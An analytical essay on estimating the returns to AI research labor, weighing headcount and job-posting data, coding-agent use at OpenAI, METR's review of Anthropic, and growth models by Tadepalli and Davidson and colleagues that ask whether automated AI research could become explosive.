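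They conclude that experiments would now be more useful than further estimates from historical data. One idea is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they innovate. Another is to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, small experiments could replace large ones. But a test at frontier scale needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organizations have.

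### The same headcount with faster software progress

A member of the team behind the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI research might speed up, reached the opposite result using nearly the same figures for headcount and compute but a much higher one for software progress. This forecaster estimated that since January 2023 OpenAI's headcount had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year and its experiment compute by a factor of 3.7. These are 0.83 and 1.31 log points, close to Ho and Whitfill's 0.85 and 1.3. The forecaster put software progress at a factor of 10 a year, or 2.30 log points, compared with Ho and Whitfill's 1.1.

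That gives an r of 2.76 if labor is the only input and 1.76 if compute is the only one. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, it is 2.0, about twice their figure. The two estimates therefore differ because they use different rates of software improvement; their rates of hiring are nearly the same.

The slower rate, a tripling each year, comes from a study that measured only gains in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The study excludes improvements in later training, which became more important after 2022 and again in 2024, when labs began using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The forecaster instead used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of models' overall ability, and estimated how much less training compute a later model needs to reach the same score. The estimates range from about 8 to 30 times less compute each year, depending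 heavily on which models are in the sample. Even the 8-fold rate would give an r of 1.8 with Ho and Whitfill's weights.

The faster rate fits the period better, since the staff counts also start around the release of ChatGPT. The formula assumes steady software progress, but the forecaster thinks progress has probably sped up in the last few years. If it has sped up, research input has grown by more than enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so the ratio is too low.

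Even so, an r of 2.0 isn't enough for an explosion under Ho and Whitfill's treatment of frozen compute, which requires an r of about 3. The forecaster accepts that some research labor, such as writing code for experiments, is of limited use without more compute. But it thinks research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, may not be limited in this way. There is very little data on how much taste matters. The team surveyed AI researchers for its model, and their answers implied that software would progress about 3.7 times as fast with the best human taste as with median taste.

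## Separating research labor from headcount in 2026

Most of the staff counts used to estimate r include everyone a company employs, and by early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were advertising far more jobs in sales than in research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the companies' open roles by type. Over the previous year, the share in sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

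Much of the increase came from technical jobs that help customers adopt AI, which rose from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. These jobs have titles such as "Forward Deployed Engineer", so counting only engineers wouldn't isolate research labor either.

Postings are weak evidence about existing staff. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 listings, about 50 of them in research. If each research listing led to several hires and each sales listing to one, research would have a much larger share of new staff than of openings. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of both companies' postings, which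 makes it easier to follow the mix over time but doesn't record whom they hired.

A yearly count of research staff would be much better. Without one, forecasters have to assume what share of staff do research, and Whitfill and Wu assumed this share stayed constant. The table shows how much this assumption matters for a company whose headcount grows by a factor of 2.3 a year and whose research share starts at 40%. The shares are illustrative, and r is again calculated by assuming that software efficiency triples every year and that labor is the only input.

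| What happens to the research share | Yearly growth of research staff | Log points per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 40% | 2.3 times | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| Falls to 30% over three years | 2.1 times | 0.74 | 1.49 |
| Falls to 30% in one year | 1.7 times | 0.55 | 2.02 |
| Only a tenth of new hires do research | 1.3 times | 0.28 | 3.90 |

The last row shows what would happen if new hires matched the mix of openings. A company with 1,000 employees, 400 of them researchers, would add 1,300 people but only 130 researchers. That is an extreme case. A fall from 40% to 30% in a single year is also extreme, because after five years at that pace researchers would make up less than a tenth of the staff. The three-year fall seems a more reasonable guess for the period since ChatGPT, and it raises r by about an eighth.

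Research staff can also grow faster than effective research labor. Ekerdt and Wu (2025) suggest that a company that hires quickly may have to take weaker candidates, so the average researcher contributes less. New researchers also need time to learn a lab's code and methods. If a lab adds 130 researchers for every 100 it has, and each newcomer contributes half as much as an existing researcher, research staff grow by a factor of 2.3 but effective labor grows by a factor of only 1.65. That would raise r from 1.32 to 2.19. Average researcher quality could also have risen, because the leading labs became richer and better known after 2022 and could attract people who might once have turned them down. There seems to be no good measurement of how average quality has changed.

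### Work done by AI agents

A falling research share or falling quality makes the denominator of r smaller, while work done by AI makes it larger. AI work at OpenAI grew very quickly in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and carries out other computer tasks. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than humans worked.

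Spending grew quickly too. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart of the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Median use rose from near zero in February to about $150 in June and about $600 in August. From June to August, that is equivalent to doubling every month, the same rate that Epoch AI found for OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, so a minority of heavy users probably accounts for much of the agents' running time.

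Running time can include hours that agents spend on failed approaches or on repeating one another's work, so it does not measure how much research was done. OpenAI found that agents succeeded more often between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Most of the growth was in code, technical help and monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents produced. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures.

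The human count in the ratio is also imprecise, because OpenAI calls anyone in its research organization a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The 3.1 figure therefore compares agents with a larger group than research staff in the strict sense.

If an hour of agent time counts as an hour of human time, total labor is 4.1 times human labor alone, so agents add ln 4.1, or 1.41 log points, as a rough upper figure. If an agent-hour is worth a tenth of a human hour, total labor is 1.31 times human labor and agents add 0.27 log points. Neither figure is a strict limit, since an agent can write some programs many times faster than a person can, and an hour of its time may then be worth more than a human hour.

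Simple addition also assumes that agents can take over any part of the work. Tadepalli instead treats research as a range of tasks that all have to get done, so extra work on one only partly makes up for a lack of work on another. In this model, humans move from the tasks AI can do to the rest, which then limit progress. Suppose AI can do a fifth of research tasks, and an agent-hour equals a human hour on those tasks. With Tadepalli's baseline figure for how well tasks substitute for one another, 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would raise research capacity by a factor of 1.64, or 0.50 log points. Unlimited agents would raise it by a factor of only 1.77. If AI could do half the tasks, the same amount of agent labor would raise capacity by a factor of 3.2.

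The share of tasks that AI can do therefore matters more than the number of hours it runs. Tadepalli describes a study by Favaro and Wright (2026) that comes close to measuring this share. They sorted Anthropic's model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. But they published only totals, not the categories or their ratings, so Tadepalli couldn't use the study to estimate how quickly the share was rising.

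Another approach is to infer labor from the speed of progress. Globaia summarizes an August to October 2026 review of Anthropic by METR, an independent AI evaluator. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, with substantial uncertainty. On those figures, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. In the Jones equation, with labor as the only input, that speedup requires 1.8 times the effective labor if λ = 1 (0.59 log points) and 2.7 times if λ = 0.6 (0.98 log points). Both values fall between the two figures for OpenAI's agents.

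However, the conversion from labor to progress is very uncertain. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate and guesses that progress would double if employees worked about five times as fast. If progress depends on labor speed raised to a fixed power, the power is about 0.19 on Anthropic's estimate and 0.43 on Redwood's. A 1.8-fold speedup in progress would then take more than 20 times the labor on Anthropic's estimate, or about four times on Redwood's. METR's result therefore supports the view that AI was already contributing a lot by autumn 2026, but it can't be converted into a precise figure for effective labor.

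### How two 2026 models use the rate

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, so software research doesn't have to sustain the acceleration alone. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

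Davidson and colleagues set the model's growth rate for software researchers at 110% a year. They inferred this rate from the growth of software efficiency, not from a count of researchers, by assuming that r is about 1, which makes research input grow as fast as efficiency. This is a reasonable way to fill in a missing number, but it provides no evidence about whether r is above or below 1, because calculating r from the 110% would just return the assumed value.

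Davidson and colleagues describe their rate as lower than the 140% growth in headcount from Epoch AI's data. A lower rate for researchers would make sense, given how many of the new jobs are in sales. But the comparison depends on both percentages being in the same unit:

| Figure | Read as an ordinary increase | Read as a log rate |
|---|---|---|
| 110% for software researchers | 2.1 times a year (0.74 log points) | 3.0 times a year (1.10 log points) |
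| 140% for headcount | 2.4 times a year (0.88 log points) | 4.1 times a year (1.40 log points) |

The 140% is almost certainly an ordinary increase, because the staff counts fit growth of 2.4 times a year, not the 4.1 times that a log rate would imply. The 110% looks more like a log rate. If Davidson and colleagues started from the common estimate that software efficiency triples each year, setting r to 1 gives 1.10 log points. The inferred number of researchers would then grow faster than headcount rather than more slowly. Research staff have probably grown more slowly than headcount, so their actual growth would be below the rate that r = 1 requires, which would put r above 1.

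Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, uses staff data. It replaces the single test of whether r exceeds 1 with two tests: efficiency and capability must each improve fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per unit of computing power on tasks it has already automated, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If capability lags, human work on the remaining tasks limits overall progress. If efficiency lags, a lab spreads a fixed supply of chips over more tasks without gaining extra AI labor.

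The growth of research labor is the denominator in both tests:

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = k·s·g_h / ((1 − σ)·g_R)

- g_ν is the growth of efficiency, 0.92 log points a year.
- g_R is the growth of research labor, 0.86.
- g_h is the growth of METR's time horizon, 1.93. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time.
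- s is the part of that growth due to better software rather than more computing power, 0.46.
- k describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. At the baseline of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.
- σ is how easily one research task substitutes for another, 0.61. (Whitfill and Wu's σ is about substituting compute for labor.)

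Efficiency returns are 1.07 and capability returns are 3.45. Both are above 1, but efficiency returns would fall below 1 if the labor growth rate were above 0.92, or 2.5 times a year.

Tadepalli's rate of 0.86 lies between Ho and Whitfill's 0.85 for OpenAI and the 0.88 implied by the 140% figure. Both rely on Epoch AI's headcounts, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Tadepalli allows a range of 0.64 to 1.15, or growth of 1.9 to 3.2 times a year. With everything else at baseline, efficiency returns are 1.44 at the bottom of this range and 0.80 at the top. Capability returns stay above 1 throughout, between about 2.6 and 4.6.

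To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. 49% of the draws passed both tests, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Learning the true growth of research labor would remove 11% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 45% for the growth of efficiency. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

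These shares depend on how wide Tadepalli made each range. The range for efficiency growth runs from 0.42 to 2.02, nearly a factor of five, while the range for labor growth covers less than a factor of two and is centered on headcount growth. If a company's headcount grows 2.3-fold in a year while its research share falls from 40% to 30%, its research labor growth is only 0.55, which is outside the range and would put efficiency returns at about 1.7. A range that allowed for changes in research share and quality would be wider, and labor growth would probably account for more than 11% of the uncertainty. Efficiency growth would very likely still matter most.

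The choice of efficiency data also changes the result about as much as a large error in hiring would. Only one of the four estimates behind Tadepalli's baseline of 0.92 measures the computing power needed to run a model. That estimate, 1.17, is based on the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Used alone, it would give efficiency returns of 1.36. Its advantage is that it covers a period after ChatGPT's release, but it relies on a small set of publicly available models.

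### Whether AI labor was small enough to ignore

Tadepalli uses staff growth to measure the growth of all research labor, which works only if AI did little of the research over the same period. OpenAI's figures suggest this was roughly true until 2026, since its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of that year. The staff data start in late 2022 and the newest efficiency data end in November 2025, so most of the growth in agent use came after the period Tadepalli was trying to measure.

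The assumption gets worse if the period is extended to mid-August 2026. The next table spreads the agents' contribution over the 3.7 years from ChatGPT's release to that date and adds it to Tadepalli's 0.86. It keeps efficiency growth at 0.92 and treats OpenAI's agent use as typical of the leading labs.

| Value of the agents' work | Log points added in total | Labor growth per year | Efficiency returns |
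|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| A tenth of human work per hour | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Equal to human work, but only on a fifth of tasks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Equal to human work on all tasks | 1.41 | 1.24 | 0.74 |

Even the lowest value for agents brings the result below 1, from 1.07 to 0.99, but the data are too noisy for this change to mean much.

The table overstates the effect on cumulative research input, because the agents had been running at these levels for only a few months. If staff have grown at 0.86 log points a year for a long time, their total work to date equals about 14 months at the current staff size. Agents that averaged twice the human hours from June to mid-August would add only about five months, even if each agent hour counted as a full human hour. That would raise cumulative input by 0.31 log points instead of 1.41, and lower efficiency returns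 only to about 0.98. If each agent hour counted as a tenth of a human hour, the change would be too small to matter.

Agents could dominate the calculation over a shorter, more recent period. If they contributed almost nothing in August 2025, they added between 0.27 and 1.41 log points to current labor over the following year, compared with 0.86 from hiring. Dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 by the combined growth in labor would give returns of only 0.4 to 0.8. But efficiency growth may also have risen, as METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled suggests. With neither labor nor efficiency growing at a steady rate, forecasters using 2026 data have to estimate λ and β separately.
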